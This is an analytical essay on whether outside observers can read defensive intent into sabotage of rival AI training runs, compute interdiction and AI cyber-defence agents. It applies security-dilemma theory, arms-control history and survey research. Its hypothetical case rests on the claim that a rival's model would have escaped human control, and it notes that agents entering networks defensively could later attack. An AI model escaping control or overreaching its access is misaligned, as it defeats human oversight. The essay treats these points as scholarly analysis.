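# Can outside observers tell defensive from aggressive intent in powerful AI interventions?

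## The actions, the observers and the security dilemma

An *intervention* is a deliberate action that stops, slows or enters someone else's AI project, chips or computer systems. For example, a government can sabotage a rival's project or cut off its supply of chips, and a company can send AI agents into other people's networks. An actor who intervenes has reason to call the action defensive, whether or not it is. Rivals, third countries and the public then have to decide from the outside whether to believe the claim.

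Suppose a training run, the months of computation that produce a new AI model, fails at a state laboratory. A rival government announces that it caused the failure to prevent a catastrophe, claiming that the model would have escaped human control. The target government, one of the attacker's allies and a neutral state that trades with both sides must now judge whether the sabotage was defensive. They can examine the damage, the announcement, the attacker's record and whatever the attacker does next. The sabotage is *legible as defensive* if this outside evidence alone gives an observer good reason to believe that it was defensive.

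The announcement makes this case easier than many real ones would be, because observers who do not know who acted can hardly begin to judge why. The political scientist Karl Mueller points out that small or subtle attacks on AI projects could stay covert. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, warn that AI may make confident attribution impossible.

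An actor can disable a rival project by sabotaging a training run. *Compute interdiction* uses export controls, seizure, remote disabling or physical attack to deny a rival *compute*, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. In AI-driven cyber defence, an actor uses AI agents to find intruders or security flaws, and the search may lead the agents into systems that the actor does not own.

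The word "defensive" also covers attacks that differ in timing. A *preventive* attack forestalls a threat that the attacker expects later, while a *pre-emptive* attack forestalls one that the attacker believes is imminent. Mueller uses "preventive" for any use of force, or of related means such as cyberattacks, to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict. He adds that pre-emptive war may be legal, but merely preventive war usually is not. Writers on AI are not careful with this distinction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect states to threaten to "preemptively sabotage" AI projects that look like imminent threats to their survival. But a project can be close to completion without an attack being imminent. The government in the example acted against a model that did not yet exist, so its action was preventive in Mueller's sense.

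### Motive, aim, effect and later capability

Arguments about whether such an action was defensive often confuse four things. The motive is why the attacker acted, perhaps out of fear of an uncontrolled AI, perhaps out of a wish to win. The immediate aim is the result it tried to bring about, here a failed training run. The effect is what the target lost, which was some months of work and probably its confidence in its own systems. The fourth is what the attacker can do afterwards. It may still have access to the laboratory's network, it knows that the method works, and its own AI project continued while the target's was stalled.

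Knowing an intervention's motive, immediate aim or effect reveals very little about the other two. A government terrified of a runaway AI and a government that wants a monopoly both aim to delay the target's program, and the target loses the same months either way. Even if the first government's motive is purely defensive, the target will be at its mercy if that government finishes its own powerful AI half a year later and the target still has none.

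*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the standard treatment of the problem, gives an older example. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, so German trade and colonies were at risk in every quarrel with Britain, whatever Britain intended. British ministers found this hard to see. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, rightly told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, but when he added that for Britain "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin," he overlooked the harm the British navy could do to German trade and colonies.

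Defensive motives can also lead a state to attack. The Directory, which governed France in 1799, wanted to protect the Republic from invasion and keep its satellite regimes, and it believed that this required a military offensive. As Jervis remarks, it made no difference to France's neighbours that the French attacked from a desire for peace rather than greed. Metternich, the Austrian statesman, took the reasoning further. He held that a false step inside one state may disturb the peace of another, so the great powers had a duty to supervise the internal affairs of smaller ones. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and feared that revolution would spread to it, while Britain, an island, rejected the doctrine. A government that thinks a foreign laboratory's mistake could kill its own citizens is in something like Austria's position.

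### Jervis's four worlds

In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, so they respond in kind. Two states that only want to keep what they have can still arm against each other, each mistaking the other's precautions for preparations to attack.

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's forces and taking its territory is easier than protecting one's own. Jervis divides this variable into cost (does it take more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of offence?) and timing (is it better to strike first or to absorb the first strike?). Cost mainly drives arms races, while timing determines whether a crisis becomes a war. The second variable is *distinguishability*, or how easily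 an observer can tell a defensive capability from an offensive one. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive postures look alike | World 1, doubly dangerous: states that want only security buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first | World 2: the dilemma exists, but states with moderate demands can be secure at the same time |
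| Offensive and defensive postures differ | World 3: no dilemma, but aggression can succeed; peaceful states can act differently from aggressors and get warning of attack | World 4, doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors give themselves away |

Jervis thinks that World 2 fits most of history. Europe before 1914 came close to World 1, since leaders acted on the belief that attack had a large advantage and saw little difference between preparing to attack and preparing to defend. They were wrong about the weapons, because trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that the same decade would have belonged in World 4 if decision makers had understood the technology they had.

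A government would place AI in the left-hand column if it sees no protection against a rival's finished system and thinks its only chance is to stop the rival from finishing it. AI's row depends on how easily its uses can be told apart. AI is *dual use*, meaning that it serves both civilian and military purposes, or both defence and attack, and Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describe its civilian and military applications as often functionally identical. If the government is right about the column and the uses are this hard to distinguish, AI falls in World 1, where a frightened state and an ambitious one would sabotage the same training run. An observer could then infer very little about intent from the sabotage alone.

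### How far evidence should move an observer

Probability theory allows a more exact statement of "very little". Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, described research at the CIA, where he was an analyst, on a rule for updating beliefs:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the observer's odds on a hypothesis before seeing new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. For the hypothesis "this actor is defensive", the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the actor is defensive, divided by the probability of seeing it if the actor is aggressive. In Zlotnick's example, an analyst who thinks troops are twice as likely to move to a border if war is coming as if it is not doubles the odds of war when they move. The analysts in the trials judged only the likelihood ratio for each item of evidence,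 and a computer did the multiplying. Some psychologists had found that people are better at weighing single items than at summing up a body of evidence.

An observer who thinks there is a 25% chance that the attacker is defensive puts the odds at 1 to 3. Evidence that is four times as likely if the attacker is defensive as if it is aggressive raises the odds to 4 to 3, a probability of 57%. If the evidence is only 1.1 times as likely, the odds rise to 1.1 to 3, or about 27%. Five independent items of this weaker evidence would raise the probability only to about 35%, and five officials repeating one statement would count as one item.

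Observers who start with different beliefs can also reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose investigators find a hidden way back into the laboratory's network, which a defender is half as likely to have left as an aggressor. An ally that was 80% confident the attacker meant well drops to 67%, so it still thinks good intent is probable. A rival that started at 25% drops to 14%. Both have updated correctly, because the discovery halves each observer's odds that the attacker meant well. The ally's odds therefore remain twelve times the rival's.

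In practice the two would also disagree on the ratio. Zlotnick observed that how accurate an analyst thinks a report is depends on what the analyst already believes. In 1962, refugees from Cuba said they had seen objects resembling missiles, and an analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never be foolish enough to put missiles there tended to discount these reports. Actors also overestimate how obvious their good intentions are. In 1949 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation claiming to be its target should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, a nation's protest is evidence against it. Jervis treats the exchange as a model of how the security dilemma deepens, because a state that is sure everyone knows it is peaceful will read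 any objection as hostile.

Most assurances have a likelihood ratio close to 1. In the summer of 1962 Soviet leaders said publicly that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. A government that was shipping missiles had at least as much reason to say this as one that was not. Zlotnick adds that even an honest assurance loses value with time, because governments reconsider. Defensive equipment isn't much help as evidence either, since aggressors want it too. Hitler built a line of forts, and according to Churchill the German Foreign Minister explained in 1936 that once they were built, France could no longer come to the aid of Central Europe.

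Governments have done better when they looked for conduct that only one kind of state would choose. When Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain in January 1939 that Hitler was arming for defence, the British Prime Minister replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what the further arms were for. This kind of reasoning can also mislead. In 1930 America insisted on a 60% ratio in heavy cruisers, where Japan wanted 70%, and a Japanese spokesman inferred that the Americans were keeping open the possibility of attack. Jervis warns that such inferences often go wrong because states underestimate how much they menace others. Still, the approach is the right one, and an actor that wants others to believe it is defending itself has to do something an aggressor would not. In the sabotage case, giving a speech about safety or taking care to avoid casualties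 is not enough, since an aggressor might well do both. Stopping its own comparable training run might be enough, because an aggressor that attacked to gain the lead would be giving up that lead.

### Decisive strategic advantage

How much evidence an observer should ask for depends on the consequences of being wrong. Call the loss from trusting an aggressor *L* and the loss from resisting a genuine defender *C*. Trusting the actor is the better choice only if the probability that it is defensive exceeds *L* / (*L* + *C*). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the rival who starts at 25% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. If *L* is twenty times *C*, the threshold rises to about 95%, and the same rival needs a ratio of 60. Jervis likewise argued that the fear of being exploited is the main driver of the security dilemma, and that states that can survive a mistake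 can wait for clearer signs.

AI matters to this sum because some people expect it to make *L* enormous. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses "trampling" for the worst case, in which the holder undermines another country's survival.

Analysts disagree about whether such an advantage is possible, and for states with nuclear weapons they disagree mostly about retaliation. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm its rivals without suffering devastating retaliation. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks this unlikely. He argues that the leader would have to either find every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden stockpile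 at once in a first strike, with thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse, or build a near-perfect defence, which an enemy could still evade by smuggling weapons in. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, also hold that nuclear deterrence checks even technologically dominant states. According to Rodriguez's summary of the interview, they think a first strike 95% likely to work would still be a gamble, though very fast AI progress might leave rivals temporarily vulnerable before they could adapt.

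Fearon's case looks the stronger one when the rival has a well-hidden arsenal and time to respond. It is less reassuring for a state without nuclear weapons. A state can also act on a fear that is technically unfounded, as the armies of 1914 did. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply this point to AI in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, arguing that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Generous and colleagues think a gap of several months might be enough to provoke strikes on AI infrastructure, and note that nobody knows where states would draw their red lines.

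Patell and Guest are somewhat more hopeful because a rival can doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader is on course to get one, and that the leader would use it to trample others. A rival that gave each of these even odds, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the danger at one in eight. That leaves more room for reassurance than certainty would, and a *costly signal*, an action that reveals intentions or changes incentives because it requires a sacrifice, might lower the figure. One in eight is still a high risk of losing the state itself. Intentions can also change once the leader gains power, as officials leave and those who stay discover what they can now get away with. The target of the sabotage could read the attacker's current motive correctly and still not know who will control the attacker's AI in five years, or what they will want.

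## Whether AI tools for defence can be told apart from tools for attack

If defenders and aggressors used different AI systems, an observer could judge an intervention by which systems it used. A system can be civilian or military, and a military system can serve defence or attack. Researchers know more about the line between civilian and military technology, because many arms control treaties have depended on it.

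### Distinguishability and integration

Almost all technology is dual use, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have managed to limit warships and missiles but not cyber weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes the difference to two properties of a technology.

One relevant property of a technology is distinguishability, or how easily observers can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical form, how far military and civilian development diverge, whether armed forces deploy it in a visibly different way, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version to military use. A battleship has heavy guns and armour, and shipyards build it by a special process, so foreign intelligence services can recognise one under construction. When the military and civilian versions look alike, a state can cheat without hiding the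 technology, and its rivals need either much better intelligence or intrusive inspections to catch it.

The other property is *integration*, the breadth of a technology's use in the armed forces and the economy. Integration makes it riskier for a country to let inspectors in. An inspector who visits a drone factory to look for armed drones also sees power systems and production lines that serve many other products, and learns which factories to bomb in a war. By contrast, an inspector at a uranium plant learns little about the host's tanks and aircraft.

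The two properties give four combinations.

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions differ | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with a mix of checks | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements that states check with their own intelligence or limited inspections |
| Military and civilian versions look alike | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | The "dead zone" (cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970): talks but no agreements |

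In the dead zone states cannot trust an agreement without close inspection, and close inspection would give away too much.

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapon technologies, covering roughly the last 150 years and in a few cases much longer. Because some technologies changed character over time, they counted 29 episodes. They rated each episode on both properties and compared the ratings with the agreements that states reached or failed to reach. By their count, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. These results are weaker evidence than they sound, because Vaynman and Volpe rated both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, and one of the five episodes in the dead zone is motor vehicles, which probably few governments ever wanted to ban. The histories behind the ratings are more useful here, because they show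 whether governments could tell what a rival's equipment was for.

Soviet space rockets and missiles became easier to tell apart during the 1960s. By 1962 American intelligence had found the main Soviet space launch sites, but the space programme and the missile forces shared boosters and launch facilities. When the two powers discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the United States wanted to inspect both programmes, and the Soviet Union refused. By the late 1960s missiles were going into hardened underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and still launched from well-known sites above ground. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence easily distinguished the two, and the United States stopped demanding inspections in that decade's missile talks. Some scholars credit better spy satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 estimate focused on differences between the rockets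 themselves.

Peaceful spacecraft, by contrast, were hard to tell apart from weapons. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. During talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans answered that they would not use the shuttle as a weapon, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviet side to check this, so the promise was weak evidence of American intentions even if it was honest.

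Biotechnology blurs both distinctions. In the online appendix to their article, Vaynman and Volpe write that vaccine research and weapons research use much the same organisms, methods and equipment. Even an outsider who knows that a laboratory is military cannot easily tell whether it is preparing to protect its own country's soldiers or to infect another country's. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The United States saw little military value in the weapons, had decided to end its own programme, and assumed that the Soviet Union had few reasons to cheat. Soviet leaders took a different view and invested heavily in a secret programme, which other states found hard to detect.

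### Why AI is hard to read

None of the 29 episodes is about AI. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only form part of a weapon or improve one, including semiconductors and high-performance computers. They say they would rate both as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Their view of AI is therefore an extrapolation, and the nearest precedents are cyber weapons and recent drones.

In their 2025 chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe make a plausible case that AI falls in the dead zone for arms control, because the software that optimises a supply chain can also coordinate a swarm of attack drones. To learn what a system was for, inspectors would probably need its algorithms, its training data and the plans for its use, which would reveal a great deal about the host's other weapons and its industry. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals to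 copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can check nuclear plants without learning much about anything else.

They also expect AI to make it harder for observers to tell what other equipment is for. AI depends more on software and data than on special hardware, so an army could retrain a civilian system for war in hours, whereas conversion used to take months. AI also removes visible features. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, and a cargo ship with AI navigation and hidden missile launchers could look like any other cargo ship. The estimate of hours is a forecast and can only apply to the software, since the army would still have to install the launchers.

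In the case of the sabotaged training run, this makes it hard for the laboratory to prove that its model was for civilian use and for the attacker to prove that it was a weapon. A neutral state has no good way to check either claim.

### What shows at each stage of development

AI is not equally opaque throughout. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, went through the development of foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, and asked at each stage how well an outsider could tell civilian from military use. Alan Hickey, who wrote the paper at OpenAI, gave these ratings:

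| Stage | What an outsider might examine | Distinguishability |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Algorithms | Very low |
| | Data | Low |
| | Compute | Low to medium |
| Trained model | Its abilities | Falls as the model becomes more general, or as outsiders know less about what it can do |
| Complete system | Software around the model | Medium |
| | Hardware it controls | High |
| Deployment | Who uses it, and how | Rises if military versions are specialised; falls if civilian progress carries over to military use |

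Compute is easier to observe than the other inputs because the hardware is bulky. Training a leading model takes so much electricity and cooling that satellites and sensors may be able to detect it, though they would show only that someone is training a large model, not why. Data can be more informative if an outsider gets to see it. The huge collection of text used for a model's initial training reveals little about its purpose, but the smaller set used for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks, may reveal a lot. A set of labelled satellite images of missile launchers, for example, has few plausible civilian uses. But fine-tuning costs little, so a model that is civilian today may have a military version next month. The finished model is a fairly small file that people can copy without leaving much trace.

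Observers can more easily tell whether hardware is meant for defence or attack because it is specialised and slow to change. A model may be able to predict a missile's path, but it cannot shoot the missile down without an interceptor, and interceptors have limited ranges.

For deployment, Hickey suggests the ratio *y*/*x*, where a civilian improvement of *x* per cent brings a military improvement of *y* per cent. If the ratio is close to 1, outsiders can learn little from the civilian label. In July 2024 he thought it was low because models were too unreliable for most military work. Models have become far more capable since then, so the ratio has probably risen.

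Hickey observes that the inputs are the hardest part to identify as defensive or offensive, but also the least threatening. This is somewhat reassuring for a state deciding how to respond to a rival's finished weapons, but less so for one that fears a rival's decisive strategic advantage. That state would want to act during training or earlier, when evidence of purpose is weakest. It would be attacking a training run or a shipment of chips whose use outsiders cannot establish and the owners may not have decided.

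AI may also help the observers. Hickey expects foundation models to be good at combining satellite images, infrared readings, text and radio signals, so a state trying to deceive such a system would have to fake all of them consistently. But the same models also make fakes easier to produce, and he does not predict which effect will be larger.

### Drawing the line on purpose

Military missiles became distinguishable from space rockets because of decisions about how to build and deploy them. In their 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe point out that officials made these decisions for other reasons. The armed forces buried missiles so that they would survive an attack, and the space agencies wanted to lift heavier payloads. Governments could similarly run military AI systems on isolated networks with their own hardware, or train them on special data, and outsiders might then learn to recognise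 the signs.

The history also suggests that such signs are trustworthy when disguise would weaken a state militarily. States dug silos to protect their missiles, not to reassure rivals. A state that disguised its missiles as space rockets would have had to leave them on exposed pads, where an enemy could destroy them more easily. Silos were therefore good evidence of a rocket's purpose.

Vaynman and Volpe want to create such signs deliberately through an "AI cartel", in which the leading AI states and companies would agree on standards for AI in weapons. Military systems might have to carry a cryptographic watermark, run on distinct chips, or record their reasoning in a form people can audit. Members would check one another and supply military AI only to countries that accepted the same rules. Vaynman and Volpe base the idea on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states that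 demands safeguards from its customers. They doubt that one dominant state could enforce such rules alone, since Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have kept building competitive models despite American limits on chips. They also think a deal between two governments would leave out too many countries and companies.

States and companies have different reasons to join. For states, weapons that rivals can see may deter them. If everyone's military systems are visible, states also have less reason to fear hidden ones, and they can still negotiate limits later. Companies have commercial reasons. Certified timber sells at a higher price, and the American chemical industry accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because it stood to lose up to $600 million a year if shut out of regulated markets. Governments can also pay for enforcement that companies could not organise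 themselves, as they do with customs checks on diamonds.

These are good reasons to join, but weaker reasons to be honest afterwards. A state has an interest in marking weapons it wants rivals to see, but not weapons that work by surprise, such as a tool for sabotaging someone else's training run. Commercial incentives do not help much either, because the customer for a secret weapon is the same government that is supposed to enforce the rule.

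Finding a mark on a military system would reveal little about whether a member is honest. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an honest member marks 95% of its military systems and misses the rest by mistake, while a cheat marks 80% and hides the 20% that matter most. If an inspector starts out 50% confident that a member is honest, finding a mark on one of its military systems should raise that confidence to only 54%, while finding an unmarked military system should lower it to 20%. But to know that an unmarked system is military, the inspector must be able to tell military from civilian AI without the mark, which is the problem the mark was supposed to solve. Hickey adds that states could fake a model's digital identity, and that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon runs because its owner can change the software so easily.

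Vaynman and Volpe accept that cartel members will be tempted to cheat, and list conditions under which the temptation stays small. Members must be unable to hide an advantage for long, and the advantage must be modest. Being first to build artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that matches people at most economically valuable work, must not give a state the power to eliminate its rivals. Under those conditions, the cartel might well work for ordinary weapons such as drones and cruise missiles. But the state most likely to attack a rival's AI project is one that expects the rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and such a state believes that the conditions do not hold.

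### Whether any weapon is defensive

Even if every military system were honestly marked as military, an observer would still have to tell defence from attack. Missile silos were plainly military, but observers could not tell by looking at them whether the missiles inside were for striking first or for retaliation.

Hickey argues that observers should establish whether a technology is civilian or military before they ask whether it is offensive or defensive. He asks, for example, whether a state should classify a rival's computing power as offensive or defensive, a question with no sensible answer. His order makes sense for weapons programmes but helps less with interventions, because a company's civilian AI agents can break into a foreign network and a military system may do nothing but guard one.

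Many scholars doubt that weapons can be sorted into offensive and defensive. Jervis quotes Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat who worked on disarmament between the world wars, as saying that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Even anti-aircraft missiles, which seem defensive because they have to wait for the enemy to come to them, can support an attack. Jervis notes that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to protect its advancing troops. Hickey cites the political scientist Jack Levy among critics who find the theory of offence and defence vague and hard to measure.

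Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) take a similar view of AI in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*. They hold that whether AI serves offence or defence depends on how people develop, deploy and control it, and is not built into the technology. Pattern-recognition software, for example, can detect intruders or help them avoid detection. The paper is about harm to society as a whole, but its argument also applies to one state's attack on another.

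Although the sceptics are right about most single weapons, an observer can still learn something about intent from an arsenal. The number of weapons, their placement, their range and the doctrine for using them can all be more likely under one intention than another. Before America entered the First World War, President Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the stern, so that they could shoot at a pursuer but could not start a fight. The guns were ordinary, so an observer could infer the defensive intent only from their position.

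Limited range can also reassure a rival. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but would do badly against longer-range ones. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported American plans to deploy it, because it could defend against Iran but was not much use against Russia. Russia later objected that the launchers at an Aegis site in Romania could also fire cruise missiles, so a limit on range reassures a rival only while the rival believes the limit is fixed.

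AI has rough equivalents of all four:

- **Number.** The equivalent is the amount of compute behind a system. Chamberlain's question to Mussolini, about what further arms were for, works here too if a state runs far more than its own protection could need. But outsiders can at best estimate the size of a data centre, and cannot see how its owner divides the work.
- **Placement.** This means what the system can reach. An AI that can change only its owner's machines resembles the gun at the stern. One that already sits inside a rival's network does not, and Hickey warns that an operator who enters a network for defensive reasons can use the same access to attack later.
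- **Range.** The nearest thing is generality. The software in Aegis was reassuring partly because it could do so little else. A foundation model that tracks medium-range missiles may handle long-range ones as well, which is why Hickey would rather limit the weapons that models control than the models.
- **Doctrine.** An owner can publish rules on who may send a system outside its own network, and on what grounds. The text alone proves little, but an observer can compare it with how the owner trains its staff and what its systems do.

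Placement and generality are probably the most informative of these, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to see. Both can also change quickly. Moving a ship's guns requires a dockyard, whereas an operator can change an AI agent's permissions in seconds, so an observer who inspects the system once learns only about that moment.

Some protective measures are closer to purely defensive. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that most steps to protect a country's AI industry against attack do little to help it attack others. Spare data centres and secure backups would be examples. But these measures do not prove that a country is peaceful, just as Hitler's forts did not prove that Germany was.

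Because observers can learn so little from the tools themselves, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments dealing with AI focus on the effects of states' actions rather than on which tools they possess. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 took this approach. It prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons but left states free to make them, because others could observe their use on a battlefield. The drawback is that a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

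## How governments and publics have judged intent in the past

Leaders rarely judged a rival's intentions by its weapons, even when their governments could see those weapons clearly. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how leaders and intelligence services judged an adversary's intentions in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013). Her cases were Britain facing Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939, and the United States facing the Soviet Union under President Carter and again in Ronald Reagan's second term. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. She traced whether officials thought the adversary was expansionist, opportunistic or content with the status quo, when they changed their minds, and what evidence they gave.

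She compared three explanations. Officials might judge intent by military strength, treating a build-up as hostile and a cut as reassuring. They might judge it by actions that carry serious risks or commitments, such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty. Or their attention might be selective. Leaders would then rely on vivid experiences, above all their own meetings with the other side, while intelligence services would rely on whatever they are best at measuring, usually weapons. The third explanation fitted best. In all three periods, leaders gave little weight to whether the weapons were offensive or defensive.

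### Leaders and intelligence services

President Carter's advisers drew opposite conclusions from the same Soviet actions. In 1978 Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia against Somalia. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, had distrusted Moscow before he took office, and he saw the intervention as part of a larger plan. Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State, thought Moscow was taking advantage of an opportunity, and Carter at first agreed with him. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter said nothing else during his time in office had changed his view of Soviet goals so much. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, six months earlier and believed they understood each other, so he took the invasion personally. Vance thought the Soviet motive was mainly defensive, and he never changed his mind. None of the three based his view of Soviet intentions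 on the Soviet military build-up, although it would have supported Brzezinski's case.

The American intelligence agencies disagreed too, but they all judged Soviet intentions by Soviet military strength. Agencies that thought the Soviet Union was strong and confident predicted aggression, while those that thought it weaker predicted moderation. Yarhi-Milo points out that this reasoning was partly circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces and then inferred intentions from those estimates.

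In Britain, Neville Chamberlain trusted his own impression of Hitler. In September 1938 he wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed, despite the hardness in his face, to be a man who would keep his word. Other ministers thought Hitler's broken promises were better evidence. Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934, largely from what Hitler and other Germans were saying and writing, that Hitler was determined to overturn the order in Eastern Europe. Chamberlain gave up hope only in March 1939, when Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia and so broke a promise he had made to Chamberlain in person. Meanwhile the military chiefs were counting divisions, and in April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

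Reagan also relied on personal impressions. After several meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev, he said in 1988 that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era. The intelligence agencies treated Gorbachev's arms proposals as a tactic and did not revise their view of Soviet goals until mid-1989. Yarhi-Milo does not try to settle who was right in any of the cases, but with hindsight, Reagan's impressions served him better than Chamberlain's did. Neither man had a good way of knowing beforehand whether his impressions would mislead him.

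Her findings fit poorly with the rule of updating by likelihood ratios, since some officials did not update at all. Vance did not change his assessment after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, nor did Reagan's Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, after Gorbachev's concessions. All three cases are about democracies judging dictatorships, because the dictatorships' archives are too thin to study the reverse, so we can learn little from them about how Moscow or Beijing judges Washington's intent. If the pattern holds for AI, an intelligence service will judge a rival's intent by capabilities such as its data centres, while the president it reports to will rely on impressions from the most recent summit.

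### Experiments on the public

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States for *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*. They found the thinking behind the security dilemma in both countries, and it was stronger among the Chinese respondents.

Scholars have often recommended empathy, so the experiments also tested perspective-taking, which means seeing a situation as the other country sees it. It changed which policies people preferred, but often towards escalation. The effect depended on what people already believed, and perspective-taking could backfire when they felt that the other country threatened their identity or goals, perhaps because someone who thinks a rival is hostile may imagine a hostile plan in more detail when taking the rival's side. In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves (2023) studied a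 less confrontational subject. They asked nearly 5,000 Americans about a treaty on climate change or nuclear proliferation, after telling some of them to consider the view of the Chinese or Indian leader. Many people's answers hardly changed, while independents and moderate Republicans shifted more.

People may also try to take another's perspective and get it wrong. In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) randomly divided 839 Americans into two groups. One group rated why they found climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, on nine kinds of harm. The other group guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of the worried people's real answers, and compared the guesses with 500 sets of random ones. People who thought the issue was dangerous did better than chance. The guesses of people who did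 not think so fell within the range less often than random guesses did, although their wrong guesses missed by less. Sharing a political party or ideology did not explain the difference, and thinking about the worried people's emotions first did not help.

Nobody in that experiment had a reason to deceive anyone, so judging a foreign government's intent should be harder. In the case of the sabotaged training run, a government that thinks an escaped AI is science fiction would probably struggle to understand why another government feared one. It would be inclined to look for another motive, most obviously the wish to win.

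Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider things that theorists expect to calm the security dilemma, including whether offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart, and found that perceptions of threat did not ease readily. A survey prompt is a much weaker treatment than years of visible conduct, but the result suggests that even honest markings on military AI systems would not be enough to reassure a hostile public.

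Powerful states can also be fearful. In *The Damocles Delusion*, the political scientist Caleb Pomeroy argues from experiments in the United States and China that a sense of power makes people rely more on gut feeling and see more threats. Participants he assigned to lead a powerful state found a neighbour seeking nuclear weapons more threatening than other participants did. If this carries over to AI, the leading country may sincerely fear a rival that is well behind, and outsiders will find that fear hard to believe.

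Fear alone can produce attacks. In *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict*, Gries had 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students play a game for money in which each player could strike first to avoid being struck. Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots.

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary people, but it is probably still relevant to the officials who decide on sabotage. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, analysed 162 pairs of experimental treatments tested on both political elites and the public, and concluded that scholars overstate the difference between them. Deciding by committee does not seem to help. Wayne and colleagues (2025), in *Diplomacy by Committee*, found that groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than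 individuals did and revised it less when new signals arrived. Resolve, the willingness to fight, is different from aggressive intent, but the finding suggests that a government may struggle to correct a poor first impression it has made.

### Whether intentions can be known at all

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato thinks that great powers cannot learn one another's intentions with any confidence. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (*International Security*, winter 2014–15), he argues that intentions exist in the minds of a few leaders, who have good reasons to hide them. Outsiders can look at a state's ideology, form of government, weapons, treaties and past behaviour, but a peaceful state and an aggressive one could look similar in all these respects. Future intentions are even harder to judge because leaders change. The offensive realist John Mearsheimer concludes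 from this uncertainty that states must assume the worst.

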